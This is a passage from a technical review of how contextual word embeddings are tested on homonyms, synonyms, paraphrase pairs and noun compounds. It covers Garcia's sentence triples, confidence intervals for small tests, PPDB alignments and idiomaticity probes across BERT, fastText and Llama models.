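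Many researchers avoid the problem by replacing the sentence with a fixed prompt. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of extracting vectors for 5,000 English nouns from eight decoders. One put each noun into the question "What is the meaning of the word …?" Two used the instructions for word-association tasks, and the fourth averaged the noun's vectors over 50 ordinary sentences. In each case, the researchers averaged the vectors of the word's pieces, left out layer 0 and subtracted the mean vector of all the nouns before computing cosines.

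They then compared the cosines with the words the models chose when asked which 2 of 16 were most related to a given noun. Averaged over layers and models, the correlation was 0.43 for the definition question, 0.46 for each of the task prompts and 0.35 for the 50 sentences. The best layer was about 30 percent of the way through the network with the prompts and about 72 percent with the sentences, so a layer chosen for one method can't simply be reused for another.

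Tikhomirova and Wulff used the same definition question and found that averaging over 50 sentences predicted human data about words slightly better. They still suggest the question for large studies because it takes much less computation. The two results don't really conflict, since one concerns cosines and a model's own choices, and the other concerns what a linear model can extract.

Neither method tests a word in a particular sentence. The definition question gives "coach" the same vector whichever sense a researcher means, so it can show whether "couch" and "sofa" are close in general but not whether "coach" is close to "bus" in a sentence about travel.

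Feng and colleagues describe two methods that keep the surrounding sentence. One, called echo embeddings, feeds the text in twice and takes the word's vector from the second copy, where the model has access to the whole first copy. The other gives the decoder two-way attention and trains it further. In their tests on WiC, adding two-way attention and training the model to fill in hidden words made a small Llama model worse and a larger one better. Both improved after further training on comparing sentences.

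### Settings to report

To repeat a test, another researcher needs to know:

- the exact model and tokenizer, and how the text uses capital letters
- the layer or layers, whether numbering starts at 0, how the test combines them, and which items served to choose them
- the treatment of special tokens and punctuation
- the method for joining word pieces, with results by number of split words
- the full text of each input, including any prompt, and the form and position of the target word
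- the number of sentences per word, and whether the test averages vectors or scores
- any scaling or subtraction of a mean before the cosine

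## Hand-written sentence triples: construction, scoring and results

Garcia's hand-written dataset can reveal both word-form bias and context bias. In 2021 Garcia used it to test BERT, several multilingual models and fastText in Galician, Portuguese, Spanish and English.

### Five sentences for each sense

The dataset has up to five sentences for each sense of a homonym. For "coach" they are:

| Sentence | Sense "bus" | Sense "trainer" |
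|---|---|---|
| 1. Target word | We're going to the airport by **coach**. | That man was appointed as the new **coach**. |
| 2. Synonym, same context | We're going to the airport by **bus**. | That man was appointed as the new **trainer**. |
| 3. Different word, same context | We're going to the airport by **bicycle**. | That man was appointed as the new **president**. |
| 4. Target word, new context | … the **coach** was badly delayed by roadworks. | She has recently joined the amateur team as **coach**. |
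| 5. Synonym, new context | They had to travel everywhere by **bus**. | They need a new **trainer** for the young athletes. |

Sentences 1, 2, 4 and 5 all express one sense, so any two of them can be the same-sense pair in a triple, which gives six pairs. Any of the four matching sentences for the other sense can be the outlier, which makes 24 triples, and swapping the senses makes 24 more. Sentence 3 is the outlier in another kind of triple, where a word with a different meaning appears in the same surrounding sentence as a synonym.

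One expert per language compiled a list of homonyms from WordNet, other dictionaries and resources for language learners. The experts kept only homonyms with clearly unrelated senses and chose the most frequent of these. Many candidates had one sense that was a noun and another that was a verb, and the experts included only a few of those. They defined homonyms by spelling alone, so they included the Galician and Portuguese "sede", which is pronounced differently when it means "thirst" and when it means "headquarters".

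For each sense, the expert chose two corpus sentences that made the meaning plain, then adapted and simplified them to make sentences 1 and 4. The expert then replaced the word in sentence 1 with a synonym to make sentence 2, and found another sentence for the sense, usually with the same synonym, as sentence 5. The word for sentence 3 had to refer to a clearly different concept and still leave a grammatical, sensible sentence. Some senses lack sentences 2 and 5 because they had no suitable synonym, which helps explain why English has 138 sentences for 30 senses rather than 150.

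| Language | Homonyms | Senses | Sentences | Triples | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galician | 22 | 47 | 227 | 1,365 | 0.94 |
| English | 14 | 30 | 138 | 709 | 0.96 |
| Portuguese | 11 | 22 | 94 | 358 | 0.96 |
| Spanish | 10 | 23 | 105 | 645 | 0.95 |
| Total | 57 | 122 | 564 | 3,077 | 0.94 |

To check the labels, Garcia gave random sets of 50 sentence pairs to other native speakers, five for Galician and one for each of the other languages. If half the pairs have the same sense, a kappa of 0.96 amounts to one disagreement in 50. Several disagreements arose because a synonym was itself ambiguous. A synonym such as "trainer" can be ambiguous because it also means a running shoe in Britain. Garcia corrected a few sentences afterwards, so agreement on the final version is probably slightly higher.

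### Scoring a triple

Let a and b be the vectors of the two words with the same sense, and c the vector of the outlier. The model passes if

cos(a, b) > cos(a, c) and cos(a, b) > cos(b, c)

The cosines in the next table are invented to show how the rule works.

| a | b | c | cos(a, b) | cos(a, c) | cos(b, c) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "coach" (to the airport) | "bus" (travel everywhere) | "trainer" (appointed) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.48 | Pass |
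| "bus" (to the airport) | "coach" (roadworks) | "bicycle" (to the airport) | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.49 | Fail |

In the second row, "bus" is closer to "bicycle" than to "coach", so the triple fails even though "coach" and "bicycle" are far apart. With random vectors, each of the three cosines is equally likely to be the highest, so one triple in three would pass by chance.

Garcia's scoring follows earlier work, including a small experiment by Lake and Murphy (2020) in *Word meaning in minds and machines*. They took BERT's last-layer vector for "bank" in "She swims toward the bank" and compared it with the vectors for other words in the frame "She sees the …". The cosine was 0.74 with "shore" and 0.63 with "beach", but 0.51 with "ATM" and 0.48 with "treasury". When the sentence was about depositing something at the bank, the two financial words had the higher cosines. The margins for "lead" were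 narrower. In "She lifted the lead", the word had a cosine of 0.59 with "metal" and 0.54 with "win".

These are real cosines, but the test is easier than Garcia's. The candidate words all appear in the same sentence frame, so the frame favors none of them. Garcia's rule would also require the cosine between "bank" and "shore" to exceed the cosine between "shore" and "treasury", which share a frame. Lake and Murphy's tables omit the second cosine.

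### Four comparisons

Garcia selected four kinds of triple from the many that the sentences allow.

| Comparison | Same sense | Outlier |
|---|---|---|
| One homonym | "coach" (to the airport), "coach" (roadworks) | "coach" (appointed) |
| Synonyms of both senses | "coach" (to the airport), "bus" (travel everywhere) | "trainer" (appointed) |
| Synonym against homonym | "coach" (to the airport), "bus" (travel everywhere) | "coach" (appointed) |
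| Shared sentence | "bus" (to the airport), "coach" (roadworks) | "bicycle" (to the airport) |

The one-homonym comparison uses the same word in every sentence, so only the context can distinguish the outlier. The comparison of synonyms of both senses was meant to detect a bias towards one sense. If a model's vector for "coach" were always biased towards the trainer sense, it would lie closer to "trainer" than to "bus", even in a sentence about the airport, where it means a bus.

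In the synonym-against-homonym comparison, the outlier is spelled the same as one of the other two words, so a model with a strong word-form bias will fail. The shared-sentence comparison similarly tests for context bias, because the outlier has the same surrounding words as at least one of the synonyms.

### Results for the models of 2021

The next table gives the share of triples passed and, under each language, the number of triples. All three target words in a triple have the same part of speech, because otherwise grammar alone could reveal the outlier. The BERT rows use a separate 12-layer model for each language. Each word's vector is the concatenation of the last four layers for Galician and their sum for the other languages. The two methods gave nearly identical scores. Garcia averaged the vectors of the pieces when the tokenizer split a word.

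| Language | Vectors | One homonym | Synonyms of both senses | Synonym against homonym | Shared sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | BERT | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| | fastText | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.57 |
| | *triples* | *52* | *58* | *91* | *68* |
| Galician | BERT | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| | fastText | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| | *triples* | *105* | *149* | *229* | *135* |
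| Portuguese | BERT | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| | fastText | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.63 |
| | *triples* | *41* | *37* | *74* | *41* |
| Spanish | BERT | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| | fastText | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.81 |
| | *triples* | *49* | *71* | *110* | *59* |

English BERT passed 51 of the 52 triples with one homonym. This is strong evidence that its vectors change with the sense, but the topic of the sentence may explain part of the result, since two sentences about travel resemble each other more than either resembles one about an appointment. Garcia also averaged the vectors of all the words in each sentence, and these averages passed 79% of the same triples without singling out the target word.

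FastText should fail every triple that uses the same homonym in all three sentences, because its three vectors are identical and tie. But it passed 16 of the 52 in English. Inflection is a likely reason. If the two words with the same sense are singular and the outlier is plural, fastText gives the outlier a different vector and passes without distinguishing the senses. A new test should use the same inflected form throughout.

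An overall score would hide most of these differences. Across all the English triples, many of which fall outside these four comparisons, BERT passed 84% and fastText 48%, yet fastText did better in one of the four.

### Word-form bias

Replacing "trainer" with "coach" in the sentence about the appointment turns a triple with synonyms of both senses into one with a synonym and a homonym. Nothing else changes, so a lower score suggests that the shared spelling caused the drop. The score falls from 0.80 to 0.29 in Galician, from 0.70 to 0.41 in Spanish and from 0.54 to 0.38 in Portuguese, but only from 0.81 to 0.76 in English. The two sets of triples differ in size, so the comparison isn't exact, but a drop as large as the Galician one is hard to explain otherwise.

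The surrounding words usually contained enough information to find the outlier. On the synonym-against-homonym triples, the sentence averages scored 0.75 in Galician, 0.64 in Portuguese and 0.54 in Spanish, and the target words' vectors scored lower in all three. In these languages, the target word's vector seems to have kept too much of its original form and reflected too little of the sentence.

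The good English result holds for the English BERT models but not for contextual embeddings of English in general. Two multilingual models did worse on the same 91 triples: multilingual BERT passed about 54% of them, and the base version of XLM-RoBERTa only 23%. A small multilingual model, DistilBERT, did worst, passing none of the 74 Portuguese triples. Random vectors would have passed about 25, so this failure must be systematic.

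The Galician model may also have been at a disadvantage. Garcia further trained multilingual BERT on Galician text, keeping its vocabulary of word pieces built for many languages. That vocabulary probably splits more Galician words than one built only for Galician would, and splitting can change the cosines.

### Context bias

BERT scored lower than fastText on the shared-sentence triples in all four languages. Overall, BERT passed 128 of the 303 triples (0.42) and fastText passed 184 (0.61). FastText's vector for a word doesn't depend on the sentence, so the shared sentence has no effect on it, whereas identical surroundings make BERT's vectors for different words more alike.

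Garcia illustrates the contrast with "match". The triple with one homonym uses "He was watching a football match", a sentence about Chelsea's match with United, and advice on how to strike a match. In two-dimensional plots of English BERT's vectors, the vector for the match that lights fires separates from those for the two football matches from layer 7 onwards. The shared-sentence triple keeps the first sentence, adds "game" in a sentence about the length of a football game, and uses "stadium" in "He was watching a football stadium" as the outlier. In this triple, "match" is not near "game" at any layer.

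Sentence averages, which are dominated by the surrounding words, passed only 18% to 22% of the shared-sentence triples, well below the one third expected from guessing. BERT's word vectors did better, so they still contained some information about the word itself.

One weakness of the comparison is that it mixes two kinds of triple. A sense with all five sentences yields one triple in which "coach", "bus" and "bicycle" all appear in the airport sentence, and two in which one of the synonyms appears in a different sentence. When all three words share a sentence, the context doesn't favour any pair, so that triple hardly tests for context bias. If the 68 English triples divide in this proportion, about 45 of them test for it directly. Garcia gives a single score for both kinds, so BERT's 30 passes could include as few as 7 of those 45 or as many as 30.

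The other weakness is that the triples don't control for the words themselves. "Bicycle" appears only in the airport sentence, so a failure might mean that the model places "bus" closer to "bicycle" than to "coach" in any sentence. FastText failed 29 of the English triples for reasons unrelated to the sentences. Comparing BERT with fastText helps, but they were trained on different text and differ in much more than their use of context.

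### How much 68 triples can show

In English, BERT passed 30 of the 68 triples (0.44) and fastText passed 39 (0.57). A difference of nine triples is little evidence for a claim about how contextual embeddings work, so the uncertainty needs to be estimated.

The usual 95 percent interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations that such intervals are too optimistic for small tests. With 100 items, they contained the true value only 92.5 percent of the time. They also break down near the extremes. For BERT's 51 passes out of 52, the upper limit would be 1.02, which is impossible, and a model that passed all 52 would get an interval of zero width. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. For n items and a score of p, the Wilson interval is

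(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

On the 68 shared-sentence triples, the intervals for accuracy are 0.33 to 0.56 for BERT and 0.46 to 0.68 for fastText. The two intervals overlap, and BERT's barely includes the one third expected from guessing.

These intervals treat the triples as independent, but the three from each sense all use the same sentence 3. For fastText they are nearly always the same test repeated, because "coach", "bus" and "bicycle" have the same three cosines whatever the sentences. The 68 triples therefore test fastText on only about 23 separate sets of words, which widens its interval to between 0.38 and 0.75. BERT's vectors do change between the three triples, so its true interval lies between the one above and 0.26 to 0.64, the result if the three always passed or failed together. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that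 ignoring such groups can greatly understate the error. On one reading test with several questions per passage, the corrected standard error was about three times the uncorrected one.

Overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are equally good, particularly when both were tested on the same items. Miller recommends comparing them item by item, since some items are hard for every model. That requires knowing which triples each model passed, but the published tables give only totals. If fastText passed all 30 triples that BERT passed and nine more, a split that one-sided would arise by chance about 4 times in 1,000. If the two sets of passes overlapped only as much as chance would predict, fastText would have passed 22 triples that BERT failed, and BERT 13 that fastText failed. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 18 times in 100. Both probabilities assume that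 the triples are independent.

The English data alone therefore can't establish that fastText beats BERT here. The other languages make the case much stronger, especially Spanish, where the intervals are 0.32 to 0.57 for BERT and 0.70 to 0.89 for fastText before any correction for shared sentences. But the four languages aren't fully independent tests, because some senses occur in more than one.

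### Larger models and errors in the paper

Garcia concludes that contextual models fail to separate words with different senses in similar sentences, but the complete results in the appendix qualify this. Although no contextual model beat fastText's word vectors in any of the four languages, some came much closer than others. On the English shared-sentence triples, BERT-large, which has 24 layers, scored 0.57, the same as fastText. In Spanish, the large version of XLM-RoBERTa scored 0.71, compared with 0.44 for the Spanish BERT and 0.81 for fastText.

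Model size only partly explains the scores. The same large XLM-RoBERTa scored no more than 0.46 in English, and the large Portuguese BERT scored 0.46, above the base version's 0.37 but below fastText's 0.63. BERT-large also did at least as well as the base model in the other English comparisons, scoring 1.00 for one homonym, 0.81 for synonyms of both senses and about 0.8 for synonym against homonym.

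The paper's text disagrees with its tables in a few places:

- The text gives BERT's best shared-sentence score as 0.41, with an average of 0.42 across languages. An average can't exceed the best score, and the tables have 0.44 for both English and Spanish.
- The text describes BERT as the best model overall. In Spanish, XLM-RoBERTa-large averaged 0.67 over the four comparisons and BERT 0.60.
- BERT's average of 0.67 for synonym against homonym takes the better of the word vector and the sentence average in each language. The word vectors alone average 0.46.
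- According to a footnote, BERT scored 0.24 higher on average when the test included triples with mixed parts of speech. The counts rule this out. Even if BERT had passed all 109 of the extra English triples, its overall score would have risen only from 0.73 to 0.81.

None of these errors reverses a result, but the average of 0.67 makes word-form bias look much milder than it was.

All of these models date from 2021 or earlier, and BERT-large has only 340 million parameters, so the scores describe models of that generation. Later work has tested newer models, such as Llama and Qwen, on hand-written homonym sentences, using different measures.

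### Writing a new set of triples

Garcia's scheme still works, and a few additions would fix most of its weaknesses.

1. **Choose the homonyms.** Lists of homonyms are a better starting point than memory. *Homonymy Information for English WordNet* (2022) adds homonymy labels to WordNet automatically, and its method scored 0.97 out of 1 on 196 words labelled by hand. Keep the homonyms whose senses are both familiar and have the same part of speech.

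2. **Choose the synonym and the outlier.** Each needs the same part of speech and inflection as the target word, and the synonym must not be ambiguous in its sentence. All three words should also be about equally frequent. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity for High Frequency Words*, found that BERT's cosines understate the similarity of frequent words compared with human judgements. Two common synonyms could therefore fail against a rarer outlier because of frequency alone. The tokenizer should keep all three words whole, or split all three.

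3. **Write six sentences for each sense.** The sixth puts the outlier in a new context, such as "She repaired the old bicycle". Each shared-sentence triple then has a control with the same three words and no shared sentence. A model that passes the control and fails the original has been misled by the context. A model that fails both may simply have poor vectors for those words. Triples in which all three words share a sentence should have their own score.

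4. **Match the positions.** The target word should stand at about the same place in sentences of similar length, and never at the beginning. Wang and Zhang found unusually high similarities between words that open a sentence. The model should also receive each sentence on its own. Mickus, Paperno and colleagues (2019), in *What do you mean, BERT?*, showed that a sentence's place in the input leaves a trace in BERT's word vectors, although it has nothing to do with meaning.

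5. **Put the clues first if the test includes decoders.** In "You need to scroll down to read more", a sentence from *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, nothing before the target word points to a screen. "On this web page you need to scroll" would work for encoders and decoders alike.

6. **Have a second person label the pairs.** This annotator should see the pairs in random order, without the intended answers, and decide whether the two target words have the same sense. Garcia checked 50 pairs per language, but a set this small can have every pair checked. The annotator should also mark unnatural sentences. "He was watching a football stadium" is grammatical but odd, and so is the carpenter in *Divergent large language model predictions* who keeps tools on a "toolbar". Rewrite or drop any item that causes disagreement, then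 report kappa from before the corrections.

7. **Collect enough senses.** Further triples from the same sentences add little. Telling a pass rate of 0.44 from one of 0.57 takes about 220 independent triples for an 80 percent chance of success, if the two models' results are unrelated. Fewer are enough if the models tend to fail the same triples. At one triple per sense, 220 triples would need about 110 homonyms with two senses each, nearly eight times as many homonyms as Garcia's English set has.

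8. **Publish the result for every triple.** The three cosines show which inequality failed and by how much, and they allow item-by-item comparisons with later models. If several triples share a sense, the intervals should allow for that. In the simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the standard correction for groups still gave intervals that were too narrow on small tests, while a Bayesian model that included the groups did not.

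## Aligned paraphrases and noun compounds: testing words inside phrases of equal meaning

Hand-written sentences give clean comparisons, but only a few of them. Researchers can also take pairs of phrases already labeled as paraphrases and compare the corresponding words. In "the transport and illegal detention of" and "the transportation and illegal detention of", for example, "transport" and "transportation" should have nearly the same vector. Millions of such pairs exist, but their labels are less reliable, and the two phrases often share most of their words.

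### The Paraphrase Database

In *PPDB*, Ganitkevitch, Van Durme and Callison-Burch (2013) built the Paraphrase Database from translations. Software first matches the words of each English sentence to the words of its translation. Two English phrases that match the same foreign phrase become a candidate pair. For example, the database pairs "thrown into jail" with "imprisoned" because both match the German "festgenommen". The first release drew on 106 million sentence pairs and 22 other languages. It has about 170 million English pairs, excluding phrases paired with themselves. About 8 million are pairs of single words, 68 million are pairs of longer phrases, and the rest are pairs of patterns with slots.

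The basic score for a pair is the probability of reaching one phrase from the other by way of a translation:

p(e₂ | e₁) ≈ Σ_f p(e₂ | f) p(f | e₁)

Here e₁ and e₂ are the English phrases, and the sum runs over every foreign phrase f that translates both.

The method fails when the software matches the wrong words or when the foreign word is ambiguous. The first release ranked "embayments" as the best paraphrase of "berries" and "racks" as the third best, ahead of "raspberries". The French "baies" is a likely cause, since it can mean berries, bays or equipment racks. So the database can contain the same confusion of senses that a test is meant to detect.

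*PPDB 2.0*, by Pavlick, Rastogi and colleagues, improved the ranking by fitting a regression on 209 features to human ratings. Five people rated each of 26,455 pairs from 1 to 5, and the regression predicted the average. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the ratings, compared with 0.41 for the translation probability. Few of the pairs in the database are good. When people rated every paraphrase listed for 100 phrases taken from Wikipedia, only 16 percent averaged 3 or more, and only 4 percent averaged 4 or more. Many of the rest are related in meaning in some other way. *Adding Semantics to Data-Driven Paraphrasing*, by Pavlick, Bos and colleagues, gives the examples of "little girl" and "girl", where one implies the other, and "nobody" and "someone", which exclude each other.

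### Similarity of whole phrases, by length

Burdick and colleagues used 25,736 of the rated pairs. They ran each phrase through BERT without a surrounding sentence and averaged the vectors of its words. They then computed the cosine between the two averages in each pair. The table gives the rank correlation between these cosines and the human ratings, by the average number of words in the two phrases. The word2vec vectors come from a model they trained on Wikipedia.

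| | 1 to 2.5 words | 2.5 to 4 words | 4 to 6 words | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, all layers concatenated | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| BERT, last layer only | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| word2vec | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| The database's own score | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| *Average human rating* | *2.40* | *2.94* | *3.26* | *2.60* |
| *Pairs* | *17,517* | *5,349* | *2,870* | *25,736* |

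BERT does better than word2vec on the longer phrases but much worse on the shortest, which make up 68 percent of the pairs, so word2vec does better overall. BERT may do poorly on the shortest phrases because one or two words give it almost no context and don't resemble the text it was trained on.

The differences between rows are safer to use than the absolute figures. The database's own score correlates at 0.50 here but at 0.71 in the work that produced it, on almost the same pairs. Burdick and colleagues had to leave out 3 percent of the pairs, but that can hardly explain the gap.

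### Why 0.76 says little about synonyms

Among one-word pairs with the top rating of 5, the average cosine in BERT's last layer was 0.76, with a standard deviation of 0.12. "Garbage" and "trash" had the highest, 0.96. "Fervor" and "enthusiasm" had 0.52, close to the minimum of 0.51. Most of the other pairs near the minimum are odd, such as "completly" and "totally", or "laboratoires" and "laboratories". BERT's tokenizer splits misspelt words into pieces, and pairs in which only one word is split tend to have low cosines even without a misspelling.

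Burdick and colleagues describe these cosines as "consistently high", yet conclude that BERT "struggles to identify synonyms". Supporting either claim requires the cosines of unrelated single words, which they do not report. Their table offers indirect evidence about that baseline. For the shortest phrases, the last layer's correlation with the ratings is only 0.10, so poor paraphrases must have cosines not far below those of good ones. In the noun-compound experiments described below, unrelated phrases have an average cosine of 0.75 in a larger BERT.

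Leaving out the sentence can also change a phrase's vector, so Burdick and colleagues measured the effect on phrases from 9,780 longer paraphrase pairs. The same phrase in two different sentences had an average cosine of 0.82. Comparing each phrase's mean vector over up to 100 sentences with the vector of the phrase alone gave 0.74. They took this as reassurance that isolated phrases behave much like phrases in sentences.

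But an average over many sentences is easier to match than a single sentence, because averaging cancels out what is peculiar to each one. If the vectors have similar lengths, the cosine between the isolated phrase and the phrase in any one sentence is only about 0.74 × √0.82, or 0.67, well below the 0.82 between the phrase in two different sentences. Isolation probably affects single words more, since they have no neighbours at all.

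### Comparing the aligned words

The word-level experiment is closer to a test of synonyms in context. Burdick and colleagues took 4,000 phrase pairs from the highest-scored part of the database, each including a phrase of six or more tokens. The translation method also records which words in the two phrases correspond. They used these alignments to sort the words into four groups and compared 2,500 word pairs from each.

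| Group | Example | Found in the 4,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Same word, aligned | "action" in "plans of action for the implementation" and "action plan for the implementation" | 22,751 |
| Different words, aligned | "aim" and "view" in "aim of improving the" and "with a view to improving the" | 25,973 |
| Same word, unaligned | "the" in two different places | 2,782 |
| Different words, unaligned | "plans" in the first "action" phrase and "implementation" in the second | 163,474 |

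If the vectors tracked meaning, aligned words would have higher cosines than unaligned ones, whether or not they were the same word. In BERT, BART and GPT-2, only aligned pairs of the same word had distinctly higher cosines. The other three groups overlapped, so aligned pairs of different words did not reliably score above unaligned pairs of different words. The test is lenient, because the words around the two targets mean the same thing and are often identical.

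Some of the overlap comes from the data. The alignments are automatic, and even correctly aligned words may not be synonyms. For example, "aim" and "view" correspond only within their longer expressions. The unaligned words are also related, because they come from phrases about the same thing. Nine items, including "the", "of", "to" and a quotation mark, make up 90 percent of the unaligned repeats, so these repeats can't show whether BERT separates homonyms.

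GPT-2's cosines for aligned repeats peak sharply at 1. A decoder always produces a cosine of 1 when the two phrases are identical up to and including the repeated word, so part of GPT-2's result may have nothing to do with meaning.

Burdick and colleagues also found that BERT's cosine similarities for aligned repeats hardly depended on how many senses the word has in WordNet. They conclude that BERT handles ambiguous words well. However, both occurrences in each pair have the same sense, and a static embedding would score a perfect 1 on every pair. The result therefore shows only that BERT's vectors for ambiguous words vary no more between paraphrases than its vectors for other words.

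### Position and layers

When a word appears at different positions in two paraphrases, its two embeddings tend to have a lower cosine similarity. Over 2,181 aligned repeats, the rank correlation between the shift in position and the last-layer cosine was −0.29. For "action" in the example above, the cosine was 0.28.

Moving a word usually changes more than its position, though. "Action" follows "of" in "plan of action" but modifies "plan" in "action plan", so its grammatical role and neighbours also change. Burdick and colleagues suggest that the vectors may reflect this structure. Testing position alone would require shifting the whole phrase, for instance by putting the same few neutral words in front of it.

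Punctuation varied even more. In one pair, the aligned commas after "however" had a cosine of 0.08. Any score that averages over aligned tokens should leave out punctuation.

The cosines for the same word fell across BERT's 12 layers, and fell further when the word was unaligned. This suggests that the higher layers distinguish between uses of a word. The cosines for different words rose, for both aligned and unaligned pairs. Burdick and colleagues interpret the rise as the vectors becoming less dependent on context. The opposite explanation seems more natural: each layer mixes in more of the surrounding phrase, and since the two phrases are alike, all their words become more alike. If so, the rise for aligned words isn't evidence that BERT represents them as synonyms. The gap between aligned and unaligned words at each layer would be better evidence.

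The firmest result is that, in phrases of equal meaning, two uses of the same word have similar vectors much more reliably than two synonyms do. This difference appeared in all the models, and measuring it requires no outside baseline. How dissimilar the synonyms' vectors are is less certain, given the quality of the alignments.

The test would be more informative if researchers checked, for each content word in one phrase, whether its aligned partner is the nearest word in the other phrase. All the candidates would then share a context, and the test would need no similarity cut-off. BERTScore uses the same matching step. The phrases should appear in full sentences, and people should check the alignments.

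### Removing the help of shared words

A phrase's vector is usually the average of its words' vectors, and averaging makes any two phrases with a word in common look similar. Suppose that every word vector has length 1 and that any two different words have a cosine of c. For two-word phrases, the cosine between the averages is then

- 1 if the phrases share both words
- (1 + 3c) / (2 + 2c) if they share one
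- 2c / (1 + c) if they share none

With c = 0.3, these come to 1, 0.73 and 0.46. The calculation doesn't use the phrases' meanings, but the result would agree fairly well with human ratings, because phrases that share words often have similar meanings.

Yu and Ettinger (2020), in *Assessing Phrasal Representation and Composition in Transformers*, measured how much of the apparent success depends on shared words. They started with 3,345 phrase pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 1. "Average person" and "ordinary citizen" scored 0.724. They then selected the 410 pairs in which both phrases have the same two words in opposite orders. "Adult female" and "female adult" scored 0.812, but "law school" and "school law" scored 0.382. Averaged static embeddings give every such pair a cosine of 1, so a model can match the ratings only if its vectors reflect how the words combine.

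They tested the base versions of five transformers, including BERT and RoBERTa, at every layer. The averaged vectors agreed well with the human ratings on the full set, but the correlation was often close to zero on the reversed pairs. Putting the phrases into a sentence from Wikipedia helped somewhat, but the best correlation was still below 0.3. That was the highest result from nearly 300 combinations of model, layer and type of phrase vector, so it is probably partly luck.

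In a second experiment, Yu and Ettinger replaced the cosine with a small neural network trained to tell paraphrases in the Paraphrase Database from other pairs. Its accuracy was very high when the wrong answers were random phrases. They then built a set of 11,770 pairs in which the two phrases share exactly half their words. For "communication infrastructure", the paraphrase is "telecommunications infrastructure" and a wrong answer is "data infrastructure". On this set, accuracy fell to slightly above the 50 percent expected from guessing, and reached about 60 percent at best when the phrases were in sentences.

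Yu and Ettinger conclude that the models represent the words of a phrase faithfully but show little sign of combining their meanings. The reversed pairs support this well. The second experiment is harder to interpret, because a model could solve the "infrastructure" example without combining anything, just by representing "communication" as closer in meaning to "telecommunications" than to "data". That makes the example a test of near-synonyms. Poor results could mean that the vectors lack this information or that the network failed to learn such a fine comparison from about 8,800 training pairs. The cosines for the same pairs would help distinguish these explanations.

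Most of the models did well in a third, much smaller test. They usually placed "horse ran" closer to "gallop" than to "dissolve", and "color ran" closer to "dissolve" than to "gallop". In BERT, the vector of "ran" alone was enough to do this. But the test had only 16 combinations of phrase and comparison word, and "horse" is close to "gallop" whatever "ran" means.

### Noun compounds and their substitutes

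Noun compounds such as "grey matter" allow a stricter test because their meaning may have little to do with their individual words. "Brain" is a good synonym for "grey matter" but shares no words with it, while "silvery material" is a misleading substitute that replaces each word with one of similar meaning.

Garcia, Vieira and colleagues (2021), in *Probing for idiomaticity in vector space models*, collected 280 English and 180 Portuguese compounds that people had rated from 0 (fully idiomatic) to 5 (the meaning follows from the words). Each compound appears in three natural sentences and in a neutral one, "This is a/an …". The researchers replaced the compound with a synonym, with synonyms of its separate words, or with just one of its words, which gave 9,220 sentences in all. Since the rest of the sentence stays the same, the design resembles a triple test in which all three targets share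 a context.

These are cosines from multilingual BERT, for the compound and its substitute in natural sentences:

| Compound | Synonym | Cosine | Word-by-word substitute | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ghost town | abandoned town | 0.95 | spectre city | 0.90 |
| close call | scary situation | 0.83 | near claim | 0.86 |
| eager beaver | hard worker | 0.82 | restless rodent | 0.87 |
| wet blanket | loser | 0.77 | damp cloak | 0.91 |

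The synonym is closer only for "ghost town", where it repeats the word "town". Shared words had the same effect throughout the dataset. Of the 50 English compounds closest to their synonyms, 47 shared a word or word piece with them.

All of these cosines are high, so the comparison needs unrelated phrases as a baseline. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (He, Vieira and colleagues, 2025) added five random substitutes per compound, matched for frequency, such as "supermarket city" for "police car". This enlarged the dataset to 32,200 sentences. The paper also tested more models, including the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. The table gives average cosines for the English compounds. Sentence-BERT is a version of BERT trained to compare whole sentences.

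| Vectors | Synonym | One word of the compound | Word by word | Random | Synonym, neutral sentence | Random, neutral sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.517 | 0.840 | 0.524 | 0.419 | 0.517 | 0.423 |
| BERT-large | 0.816 | 0.849 | 0.780 | 0.746 | 0.854 | 0.855 |
| Multilingual BERT | 0.876 | 0.923 | 0.881 | 0.872 | 0.861 | 0.872 |
| Multilingual Sentence-BERT | 0.591 | 0.815 | 0.659 | 0.479 | 0.577 | 0.473 |
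| Llama 2 | 0.702 | 0.828 | 0.668 | 0.631 | 0.612 | 0.568 |

In multilingual BERT, a synonym has a cosine similarity of 0.876 with the noun compound, and a random phrase has 0.872. The synonym's lead is 0.07 in BERT-large and Llama 2. The published averages of this difference are only about 0.04 for both models, although the two calculations should agree. For BERT-large, the difference varies between compounds with a standard deviation of 0.10. If it is roughly normally distributed, a random phrase scores higher than the synonym for between a quarter and about a third of the compounds, depending on which average is used.

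Some of the random phrases are somewhat related to the originals, such as "battlefront serviceman" for "front man", which may make the baseline a little too high. The Portuguese baseline for natural sentences is unusable because its published figures almost exactly repeat those for the word-by-word substitutes.

In every row, the closest substitute is a single word of the compound. Averaging alone would produce this result, though Garcia and colleagues take it as a sign that the models favour shared words over shared meaning. Under the same assumptions as before, the cosine between one word and the average of the two is √((1 + c) / 2), which is 0.81 for c = 0.3 and 0.71 even for c = 0. Comparing synonyms with random phrases is much more informative, because neither has this built-in advantage unless the synonym repeats a word.

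### Comparing models with different baselines

A lead of 0.07 means more in a model whose random cosines are 0.75 than in one whose random cosines are 0.42, because less room remains above them. He and colleagues therefore rescale the cosine:

scaled similarity = (s − r) / (1 − r)

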